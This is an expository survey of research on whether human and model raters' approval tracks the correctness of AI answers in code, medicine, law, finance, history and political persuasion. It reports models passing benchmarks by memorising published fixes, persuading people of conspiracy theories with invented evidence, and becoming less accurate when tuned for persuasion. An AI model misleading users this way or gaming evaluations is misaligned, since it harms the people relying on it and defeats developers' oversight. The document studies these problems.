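SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard measure of AI programming, gives a model a real problem in an open-source project and runs tests on its fix. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on it. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. This can happen when a test requires something the task never mentioned, such as the exact wording of an error message. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the published fix can pass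 the tests without being able to solve a similar new problem.

Tests also accept bad code, since they check only the behavior their author thought of. A fix can pass by handling only the case in the bug report, without correcting the underlying fault. It can also work correctly but be too convoluted to maintain. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR estimated that the maintainers would have merged only about half of them. The AI systems had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as human contributors usually do, so the result may understate their usefulness.

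Newer benchmarks are designed to measure the maintainer's decision directly. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. A low score can mean that a model's changes don't work, or that they work but a maintainer would reject them for other reasons.

Merging a proposed code change is still a form of approval. Spangher and colleagues looked for the features that best predicted whether maintainers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, had merged a change. The best predictors that a program could check were whether the change broke a test that had previously passed and whether it made a failing test pass. The best written criteria included whether the accompanying message said what had changed and why, and whether the change did only one thing. Maintainers thus seem to use evidence of correctness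 that LMArena's voters usually lack, but they also consider how easy a change is to review. They may reject a correct change that their project doesn't need, or merge one with a bug that nobody has noticed.

When two programs both work, there may be no fact about which is better. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,944 pairs of solutions that differed in comments, division into functions, readability or efficiency, and asked 73 experts which solution they preferred. In a separate survey, programmers said the importance of such features depended on the project and its requirements. Approval is a reasonable target for such choices if the rater has a stable preference.

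Models often don't choose the code that fits their stated preferences. Mokhova and colleagues asked 13 models to choose between two descriptions, such as "extensive commenting" and "minimal commenting", and then between the matching programs. Many chose one description and then the program that matched the other. Qwen3-8B seemed consistent because its two choices matched 90% of the time, but when the researchers swapped the order of the options, it never switched to follow its earlier choice, which showed that it was choosing by position. A developer who trained on those verdicts would be rewarding answers for their position.

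### Reading, running and formally checking

The three ways of checking an answer differ in what they can miss and in what the rater still has to judge.

| | Reading | Running | Formal checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a pass shows | The answer seems right to this rater | The program behaves as expected on the inputs someone tried | The proof or program meets the formal statement in every case |
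| What can get through | A fluent argument with a flaw at the hard step | A fault on other inputs, or code that nobody can maintain | A correct proof of the wrong statement |
| What people must still judge | Every step | Which inputs to try and what results to expect | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Main cost | Time and expertise | Writing good tests | Translating the problem and its solution into formal language |

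Suppose a user asks for a program that finds the median of a list of numbers, and the program sorts the list and returns the item halfway along. A rater who only reads it will probably approve it, since the idea is sensible and the code is short. A rater who runs it on 3, 1 and 2 gets 2, which is right. But on 1, 2, 3 and 4 the program returns 3, while the usual definition of the median gives 2.5, the average of the two middle numbers. A rater who runs the program will find the fault only by trying a list with an even number of items.

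A formal check covers lists of every length, but its result depends on the specification. If the specification requires the average of the two middle numbers for lists of even length, the program can't be proved correct, which exposes the fault. If it requires only that no more than half of the items be smaller than the result and no more than half be larger, the program passes, because 3 meets that condition. Judging a one-sentence specification is much easier for the rater than judging a whole program. But to choose between the two specifications, the rater must know what the user meant by "middle", which a proof checker can't determine.

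## Medicine, law and finance

Medical advice is harder to check than a program, which can be run on another input. A patient can follow the advice and see what happens, but the outcome often doesn't show whether the advice was good. For example, a model might recommend a strong steroid cream for a rash that a moisturizer would have cured, and the patient might give the answer a thumbs-up when the rash clears up. Many rashes clear up without treatment, so even useless advice can appear to work.

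### Credence goods

Economists call goods and services with this problem credence goods, a term introduced in Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Buyers can judge some goods before paying, such as a chair, and others only after using them, such as a restaurant meal. In their survey *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) define a credence good as one where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Some economists use the term more broadly, for any good with qualities that are expensive to judge even after purchase. *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives the example of whether fishermen caught tuna without harming dolphins.

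Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that customers can usually tell whether a problem remains after an expert has treated it. If it is gone, they can't tell whether the treatment was right or more than they needed. Users' feedback on a model should therefore reveal too little treatment more often than too much. Paid annotators rate an answer as soon as they have read it, so they can't observe either.

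People who can judge medical advice seem to have fewer operations. In a Swiss study that Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite, the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. This fits the idea that surgeons operate too readily on people who can't question them, though physicians' families may also be healthier.

The economic theory offers two remedies. Under liability, the seller has to make good an insufficient treatment. Under verifiability, the customer can check which treatment the seller provided, as when a mechanic hands over the replaced part. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2009) tested both in an experiment with 936 participants. Liability made the market much more efficient and verifiability only slightly more so, although theory predicted that either would be enough. Letting sellers build a reputation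 also had little effect.

A model's advice is already verifiable in this sense, because the user can read all of it. But approval-based training has nothing like liability. The reward depends on what a rater thinks when reading the answer, and nobody takes it back if the advice later turns out badly. The comparison has limits, because the sellers in the experiment were people trying to earn money, while a model can give bad advice without any motive.

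### Trust, recognition and approval

The finding that people approve AI advice when it is wrong shows a gap between persuasiveness and correctness. Accounts of the research often conflate it with two other findings, that people trust the advice and that they can't tell it from a human expert's. Neither of these shows a gap. People may trust a model's advice because it is good, and readers who can't tell whether a model or an expert wrote an answer could still spot every wrong one.

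*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested how accurate AI medical answers were, whether people trusted them, and whether people could tell them from doctors' answers. NEJM AI published it in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people trusted AI legal advice and could tell it from a lawyer's. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) compared users' opinions of an AI adviser with how well they chose stocks after talking to it.

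| | Medicine: Shekar and colleagues | Law: Schneiders and colleagues | Finance: Takayanagi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 294, in three experiments | 288, in three experiments | 60, in two experiments |
| Model | GPT-3 | ChatGPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Did people trust the advice? | Yes, somewhat more than doctors' answers | Yes, slightly more than lawyers' when they didn't know the source | Yes, with average ratings of about 5 to 6 out of 7 |
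| Could they tell it from an expert's? | No | Slightly better than chance | Not tested |
| Did they approve wrong advice? | Yes, nearly as often as accurate advice | Not tested | Not tested for single answers; better and worse advisers got similar ratings |

### Medical answers and lay readers

Shekar and colleagues collected 150 questions, with doctors' answers, from the telemedicine site HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians then rated whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing yes (3 points), maybe (2) or no (1). The researchers classed answers with at least 10 of the 12 possible points as high accuracy and the rest as low accuracy. 56% of the answers were high accuracy and 44% were low.

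In the main experiment, 96 people recruited online each read ten questions, with one answer per question. The answers were drawn from a pool of 30 of each type, and participants did not know who had written them.

| | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
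| Completeness and satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Readiness to follow the advice, out of 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Ease of understanding, out of 5 | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

If calling an answer valid counts as approval, these readers had a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of about −1.4, meaning that they discriminated poorly and were extremely lenient. Highly accurate answers made up 56% of all GPT-3's answers and would make up 58% of those that such readers approved, so a developer would learn almost nothing from their approval.

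The 87% figure probably overstates how badly the readers did. An answer counted as low-accuracy even if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so the group included doubtful answers as well as wrong ones. The physicians also knew that a model had written the answers. Three of the four later rated the doctors' answers too, and they scored GPT-3's significantly lower for accuracy. Six other physicians, who rated both sets without knowing the source, found no significant difference. Some of the low ratings may therefore reflect distrust of AI, though the two groups of physicians may simply have had different standards. Even so, some of the low-accuracy answers were presumably wrong, and readers rejected only 13% of the group.

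The blind ratings also matter for interpreting readers' preference for AI answers over doctors', which was not a mistake if the two were about equally accurate. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* adds that doctors tend to volunteer their answers on such forums and may have been trying to be useful rather than to give the best answer they could. Some of the examples in the paper are hastily typed and hard to follow.

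In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer. They correctly identified the source of 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of the low-accuracy ones. They were about as confident when wrong as when right. In the last experiment, telling readers that a doctor had written the answers raised their trust in GPT-3's accurate answers but had no significant effect on their trust in its inaccurate ones.

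These readers all imagined they were patients. A real patient knows more about the symptoms, has more to lose, and could ask a follow-up question, which the experiments did not allow. These differences could make real patients better or worse at spotting errors.

### How well physicians agree

Physicians mostly agree on whether a clinical answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians graded five models' answers on a core set of 200 items. On average, two physicians gave the same verdict 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, averaged 0.61. If their errors were independent, each physician would have been right about 91% of the time, compared with about 95% for the graders of mathematical proofs described earlier. The true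 figure could be lower if physicians share mistakes, but the estimate is well above lay readers' accuracy, even allowing for the different questions.

Agreement is weaker when physicians grade the qualities of an answer instead of its correctness. OpenAI's HealthBench test scores health answers against written criteria, which developers can also use to train models. To check the scoring, OpenAI had physicians mark whether answers met 34 of these criteria, such as those on emergency referrals and asking for missing context. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians, with usually two physicians judging each case.

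The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases, so the physicians agreed only somewhat more often than chance. For comparison, Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examining breast biopsies reached the expected diagnosis 75% of the time, and only 48% of the time in borderline cases.

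Differences in leniency explain very little of this disagreement. The physician doing the grading accounted for 2.4% of the variation in grades, and the criterion being applied accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 82% came from the particular case, how a particular physician saw it, or inconsistent grading. Physicians disagreed mainly over borderline answers, but this is partly built into the analysis, which used the same grades to measure an answer's quality.

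Missing context and ambiguous wording in the patient's question raised the odds that physicians disagreed about a response about two and a half times. Uncertainty in medical knowledge had no detectable effect, possibly because physicians know when medicine has no settled answer and agree that a good response should say so. But if a question leaves out the patient's age, each physician may imagine a different patient. A developer could reduce disagreement only a little by supplying the missing facts, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

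### What clinicians prefer

Even when experts are the judges, preference is a looser test than grading. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a site where clinicians ask their own medical questions and choose between answers from two unnamed models. By November 2025, 357 users had submitted 1,571 preferences among 12 models. About a third of the questions were about medical knowledge or evidence, and another third were about treatment and guidelines.

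Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of the preferences. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth accuracy. Some clinicians caught definite errors. One noticed that a model had described a balloon-shaped structure in an image of brain tissue, while the other model had correctly identified a flame-shaped tangle typical of Alzheimer's disease. Another found that a reference did not seem to exist. A lay reader would be unlikely to notice the first error, though anyone could look up a reference.

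The reasons clinicians gave for their choices don't show that they care more about detail than accuracy. If both answers are correct, clinicians can't choose between them on accuracy, just as users couldn't for most of the mathematical prompts on LMArena. Wu and colleagues did not record which answers were correct, and the clinicians who explained their choices may not be typical of the rest.

Style apparently had some influence on clinicians' preferences. Preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. Length no longer mattered once the analysis controlled for model and formatting, but bold text and lists still did. Doctors who are short of time may have good reason to prefer lists. The ranking of models changed little after the correction for style.

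### Models in place of clinicians

HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to apply its criteria because physicians' time is expensive. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. Its macro-F1 against their grades was 0.709, where random grading scores about 0.5. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews on medical topics, and got 0.707 when it repeated the check on a sample. The physicians split on more than a fifth of the cases, so matching their level of agreement is a modest achievement.

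Small models do much worse with medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions from five sets of medical images, then asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. Five models that judged answers about both medical and general images accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on the medical ones, though the medical questions may have been harder.

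Each model was also more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient it was and how convincing each model's errors were. Hiding the proposed answer and having the model solve the problem again helped little, because the model repeated the error, or made a compatible one, 79% of the time. When the researchers used the verdicts as feedback over five rounds of self-correction, the models corrected at most 6% of their initially wrong answers in any of the five sets.

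Jin and colleagues got better results by narrowing the question. Their method identifies a visible detail that separates the proposed answer from a rival one, such as which side of the body a finding is on. The model then looks for that detail without seeing either answer, and accepts the proposed answer only if the detail supports it. This lowered false acceptance by 14.6 points compared with the best method that had the model judge without seeing the proposed answer. It works because it turns a judgment into something the rater can check, which is the same reason Fok and Weld gave for why explanations can be useful.

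### Legal advice without a measure of correctness

Schneiders and colleagues wrote 18 legal problems about traffic, planning and property, based on questions from a British internet forum. Three lawyers and ChatGPT-4o each gave short advice on them. Members of the public in the UK then rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

| Participants | Average for the model's advice | Average for the lawyers' advice |
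|---|---|---|
| 50 who didn't know the source | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 50 who knew the source | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 78 in a second experiment, who didn't know the source | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who didn't know the source significantly preferred the model's advice to the lawyers' in both experiments, while those who knew it showed no significant preference. Another 110 people tried to identify which advice came from a lawyer. They had a 59% chance of rating a lawyer's text as more likely to be a lawyer's than a model's text. This corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3 for recognizing the source, which doesn't measure how well people recognize correct advice.

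Schneiders and colleagues state that they did not evaluate whether the advice was accurate. Their results therefore show that participants preferred the model's advice, but not whether they were wrong to do so.

Some of the published examples suggest that the model's advice wasn't always better. One person wanted to build a metal fence, but the council had refused permission and insisted on plain timber. The model advised complying and cited two planning laws. The lawyer replied that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain height requirements, whatever its material or color, unless special rules apply, as in a conservation area. If the lawyer is right, someone who followed the model's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build. They would probably never find out, because the council would have no reason to complain about a timber fence.

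In another case, someone asked about a parent's ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The model repeated this name and explained what the section prohibits. The lawyer thought the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained that law instead. The model's answer may well look more responsive to a lay reader because it accepts the question as asked.

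The model's texts were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, so the usual preference for long answers can't explain the result. They were also harder to read, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they did not test this. The lawyers were unpaid and not used to giving one-paragraph advice, and they normally hedge, which may have made readers somewhat less confident in them.

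### Satisfaction with financial advisers

Takayanagi and colleagues gave each participant a description of an investor to play, such as a cautious one who wanted regular dividends. In a chat with a model, the participant answered questions about the investor's preferences and then discussed four stocks, one at a time. Afterward the participant ranked the stocks and rated the model as an adviser. A financial expert had scored each stock by how many of the investor's three preferences it met, so the correct ranking depended on how well the stocks suited the investor, not on their later returns.

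Twenty-nine people compared an adviser that had no information about the investor with a personalized one, which received a summary of the first conversation. Another 31 compared two personalized advisers with different personalities. The table shows the average correlation between participants' rankings and the expert's, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

| Adviser | Correlation with the expert's ranking | Satisfaction, out of 7 | Willingness to use it, out of 7 |
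|---|---|---|---|
| Not personalized | 0.11 | 5.35 | 5.31 |
| Personalized | 0.31 | 5.69 | 5.48 |
| Personalized, extroverted | 0.12 | 5.58 | 5.46 |
| Personalized, conscientious | 0.26 | 5.27 | 4.89 |

Participants were significantly more willing to use the extroverted adviser than the conscientious one, even though they ranked the stocks worse after talking to it. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that users are insensitive to the quality of financial advice, or even prefer worse advice.

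It is fairly clear that people preferred the extroverted adviser, but the evidence that its advice was worse is weaker than it looks. With only four stocks, someone ranking them at random would often get a high or low correlation. If two groups of 31 people ranked at random, a difference of about 0.15 between their average correlations would not be unusual, and the averages for the two personalities differed by 0.14.

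The comparison is firmer for cases in which the model had correctly captured most of the investor's preferences. In those cases, the personalized adviser's correlation was 0.48, significantly better than the 0.11 for the adviser without the information. None of the participants' seven ratings, which included trust, usefulness and satisfaction, differed significantly between the two advisers at the 5% level. But all seven were slightly higher for the personalized adviser, so participants may have noticed a difference that the sample was too small to confirm.

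When the model had misunderstood the investor, the correlation was −0.23, so participants tended to rank unsuitable stocks above suitable ones. Sometimes the participants caused the misunderstanding, for example by confusing growth stocks with value stocks. Advice based on a client's mistake will seem to fit what the client said, and a client who made the mistake probably won't see the problem.

The extroverted adviser used more positive words and fewer that expressed uncertainty. It tended to emphasize a stock's strengths and skip over serious drawbacks. Several participants called it clear, assertive and cheerful, and described the conscientious adviser as less confident. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that people trust an answer more when it sounds confident. Training an AI financial adviser on this kind of approval could teach it to leave out the risks.

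### Fewer errors, but not necessarily easier ones

Most of these experiments used older models. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the Llama model was small even for its time. Current models make far fewer medical errors. On HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI test of clinical tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 on its own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Answers written by physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. OpenAI built both the test and the product, and The Decoder notes that it is unclear how much of the product's lead over the ordinary GPT-5.4 comes from the design of the test.

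A score like this measures how good the answers are, but not whether a patient would notice the bad ones. Shekar and colleagues tested only GPT-3, but they expect their findings to hold for newer models because these still invent information. The errors that remain in newer models could be easier to spot if most are strange lapses, or harder if most concern exceptions that only a specialist knows. Recchia and colleagues' experiment, which included surgery and contract law, gives some reason to expect that they will be harder to spot, since beginners did no better after 20 minutes of research than they would have by accepting everything GPT-4 wrote.

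Suppose a newer model gets 95% of its answers right, and readers approve 95% of its correct answers and 87% of its wrong ones, the same rates as for GPT-3's high- and low-accuracy answers. Of 1,000 answers, they would approve about 903 of the 950 correct ones and 44 of the 50 wrong ones. Just over 95% of the approved answers would be correct, but this would not show that the readers are good judges, because approving every answer would give 95%. Patients would be much safer with this model than with GPT-3, but training it further on readers' approval would still reward nearly nine out of ten of its mistakes.

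## History, politics and contested facts

Physicians can usually settle whether a medical answer was wrong, even when the patient can't. But experts can't settle many questions about history and politics, and readers often hold a view before they see the answer. Readers' approval might still track the truth in these subjects if true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. Several large experiments have tested this with conspiracy theories and quiz questions. In history, much depends on the question, because readers can approve of a wrong answer only if a correct one exists.

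### Which historical questions have a correct answer

In February 1919, workers in Seattle held a general strike that lasted five days. Someone could ask a model several things about it.

| Question | Is correctness defined? | What a rater could check |
|---|---|---|
| When did the strike begin? | Yes, February 6 | The date, in any reference work |
| Why did it end after five days? | Partly. The evidence rules out some explanations and leaves others standing | The facts cited, but not how much each cause mattered |
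| Were the strikers justified? | Only after a choice of values | The facts on which the verdict relies |

Knowledge of dates, places and quantities is easy to test. *If the Sources Could Talk* (2023) tested models on the kind of history questions undergraduates face and marked each answer right or wrong. Without the historical texts, the models tended to fail on specific questions, such as the population of Ireland in 1841. An invented figure looks as plausible as the real one, but a reader who doubts it can look it up.

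Some events are well documented but still contested because a government or movement promotes another version. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) collects 500 of these from 45 countries and regions, and pairs the mainstream scholarly account of each with a documented revisionist one. One is the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, when a waste tank exploded and spread radiation across the Urals. The paper shows a museum label that a model wrote when asked about a significant Soviet industrial accident of that year. The label gives an entirely fictional account of a burst dam, with a date, a river and hundreds of deaths, and a visitor who had never heard of Kyshtym would have no reason to doubt it.

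In a study by Ortu and colleagues, three model judges compared five models' answers with factual and revisionist accounts of history. By majority verdict, 11% to 32% of the answers to neutral prompts were no closer to the factual account than to the revisionist one. The range was 81% to 97% when the prompts asked for the revisionist version. Ortu and colleagues compiled the accounts without professional historians and don't treat them as definitive.

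They mark an answer down for presenting the two accounts as equally valid. That makes sense for Kyshtym, where one account is a cover story. But setting out both sides may be the best answer to whether the Seattle strikers were justified. A rater who likes balance in general will therefore approve some answers that are wrong because they treat a false account as equally valid.

### What voters prefer on disputed questions

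Jung and colleagues used three models to find 1,158 LMArena prompts about political or historical disputes on which reasonable people differ, and to label whether each answer took a position or presented several viewpoints. Only 139 of the 2,316 answers took a position. In the 81 untied comparisons where only one answer took a position, voters chose that answer 54% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 65%, so voters may have no preference or a moderate one that 81 votes are too few to detect.

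These votes show only which answers voters preferred. No one recorded whether the positions were correct, and for a prompt like "Which country is right: Israel or Palestine?" there was no agreed answer to record. Other prompts concerned the Tiananmen Square protests, where a blunt statement may simply be factual. It was also difficult to decide what counted as a position. Three people who labeled a sample of the answers had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. Jung and colleagues warn that rankings based on such votes may favor models that share the views of the largest groups of voters.

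To measure the gap between persuasiveness and correctness in history, researchers would have to show ordinary readers answers that specialists had already marked right or wrong, as Shekar and colleagues did for medicine. Almost nobody seems to have done this. Ortu and colleagues used models as judges, and in *If the Sources Could Talk* the researchers did the grading themselves. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people recalled facts from AI-generated and human-written historical summaries, but people can remember an answer they didn't believe. History has no established false-positive rate to compare with the 87% for doubtful medical answers. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which models try to change people's minds.

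### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are useful for testing whether truth has an advantage in persuasion, because most are false and many people half believe one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people whose rating was between 25 and 75 took part. A model then argued for or against the theory in a text conversation, and participants rated their belief again. An automatic fact-check in the first three experiments classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model that argued against a theory was nearly always arguing for the true position.

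In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, they required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Experiment and model | People | Change in belief when arguing for | Change in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| 2, standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
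| 3, GPT-4o told to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| 4, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,272 in all | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| 4, Gemini 3 Pro | | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| 4, Grok 4 | | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| 4, GPT-5.2 | | −14.0 | | 4% |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o raised belief in the theories about as much as it lowered it. Claude moved people further toward the theories than away from them, and Gemini did the reverse, so truth had no consistent advantage in changing the average person's mind. Jones and colleagues likewise found that truth had almost no advantage among people who were only 50% confident of their first answer. Costello and colleagues had deliberately recruited people who were unsure, so firm believers and firm skeptics might react differently.

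Large changes of mind were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The later experiments showed the same pattern. This may be because one decisive fact can disprove a false theory, while the case for it can only add to suspicions.

The beliefs the models induced were also easy to reverse. Participants who had heard the case for a theory learned that the AI had probably given them false information, then talked to a second model that rebutted each false claim. Their belief fell by 19 points in the first experiment and 15 in the second, ending slightly below its level before the first conversation. However, the second model had a transcript of that conversation and instructions to look for errors, whereas a rater who sees a single answer has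 no such help.

Participants also judged the models' arguments, a task closer to what a rater does. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of arguments for the theories at 4.11 out of 5 on average, and arguments against them at 3.84. If those ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen argument for a theory would outscore a randomly chosen argument against one about 59% of the time. They also found the model that promoted the theory more informative and collaborative, though no less biased. The second experiment gave similar results.

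Agreement could explain much of this, since everyone had chosen a theory they found partly credible and a model arguing against it had to contradict them. The direction of the preference is also less certain. Costello and colleagues analyzed all four experiments together, including only conversations in which the model argued as instructed, and report higher ratings for the models that argued against the theories. They don't explain the discrepancy.

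### Accurate claims that mislead

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two thirds less effective at promoting theories but left it about as effective at refuting them. Part of the drop occurred because the model failed to support the theory in 15% of the conversations in which it was told to, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. Belief fell by an average of 14 points in the conversations in which it failed.

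GPT-5.2 did much the same without being told to be accurate. When instructed to promote a theory, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. Claude, Gemini and Grok complied in 88% to 97% of conversations. A model's ability to mislead people therefore depends a good deal on how its developer trained it, as well as on its readers' judgment.

Even so, when GPT-4o did argue for a theory using only accurate claims, it had 64% of the effect that the standard version had in the second experiment. It could choose suggestive facts and leave out their context. For example, NASA did lose its original tapes of the first moonwalk, which sounds suspicious to anyone who doesn't know that television recordings survive. A rater who checked every sentence of such an argument would find no errors and might approve a false conclusion. The same problem affects any rubric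 or automatic fact-checker that scores claims one at a time, and it seems especially serious for historical explanations because they depend on the writer's selection of facts.

People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After they heard the case against the theory, the share who would publicly support it fell by 24 points and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22. Hearing the case for it raised public support by about 9 points with Claude and with Grok, narrowly missing significance in both cases, and had no significant effect with Gemini. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care before sharing something that may be false. Annotators choose the better of two answers in private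 and risk no embarrassment, so this caution may not carry over to their choices.

### Quiz questions with known answers

True claims seem to have a larger persuasive advantage over false ones when people have some knowledge to draw on. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people answer ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they were promoting.

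A second study used DeepSeek v3 as the persuader and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories.

| Persuader | Correct when working alone | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid participants | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek v3, second study | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

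In both studies, the share of people's errors that honest arguments corrected was clearly larger than the share of correct answers that deceptive arguments overturned. Claude's honest arguments removed about 41% of the errors that people would have made alone (12.2 of 29.8 points), while its deceptive ones overturned about 22% of the correct answers (15.1 of 70.2). For DeepSeek, the figures are 34% and 23%. The models' deceptive arguments lowered accuracy by more points than their honest ones raised it, but people working alone already got 70% right, so Claude had many more correct answers to overturn than errors to fix.

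Claude was more persuasive than the paid human persuaders for both right and wrong answers, but its lead was larger for wrong ones. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer Claude was promoting 46% of the time, compared with 35% for human persuaders. For right answers, the figures were 89% and 85%. DeepSeek beat the human persuaders significantly only when it promoted wrong answers. That comparison is weaker because the human figures came from the first study.

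Confident language may explain some of Claude's lead. Liu and colleagues found that it used more words like "completely" and "totally", which were associated with more success. But DeepSeek used them even more often and was less persuasive overall, so confident language can't explain the whole lead.

Quiz takers learned to resist the models somewhat. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while its success in arguing for right answers didn't change significantly. After staying at least 80% sure of the correct answer while Claude argued against it, people followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Jones and colleagues saw no such wariness in people who had resisted a model's false claims. Unlike Jones and colleagues, Liu and colleagues had warned quiz takers that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful". Such a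 warning might make raters more alert, though neither experiment tested this.

### Political arguments and the accuracy of their claims

Political questions, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants, often have no agreed correct answer, so researchers who study political persuasion check the factual claims a model makes while arguing. The largest such project is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues before and after a conversation in which one of 19 models tried to persuade them. An AI system with web search then checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and rated 81% of them as accurate. On a subset of the claims, its ratings correlated with those of professional fact-checkers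 at 0.84.

Personalizing the argument added less than one percentage point to the models' effect on opinion. The instruction that worked best, to provide facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. The same instruction made the most persuasive models less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under this instruction and 78% of the time under others.

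The researchers also changed the models themselves. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The arguing model then generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one. In a second method, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The table also compares two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently after the initial stage.

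| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply (open-source models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations (open-source models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

Changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate, but the false claims don't seem to be why the models were more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, persuasion rose with the number of claims, and for a given total, the number of inaccurate ones made no detectable difference. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Scientific American that a model that runs out of accurate evidence "has to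 start grasping at straws".

This means readers gave credit for claims without much regard to whether they were true. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of 0.9.

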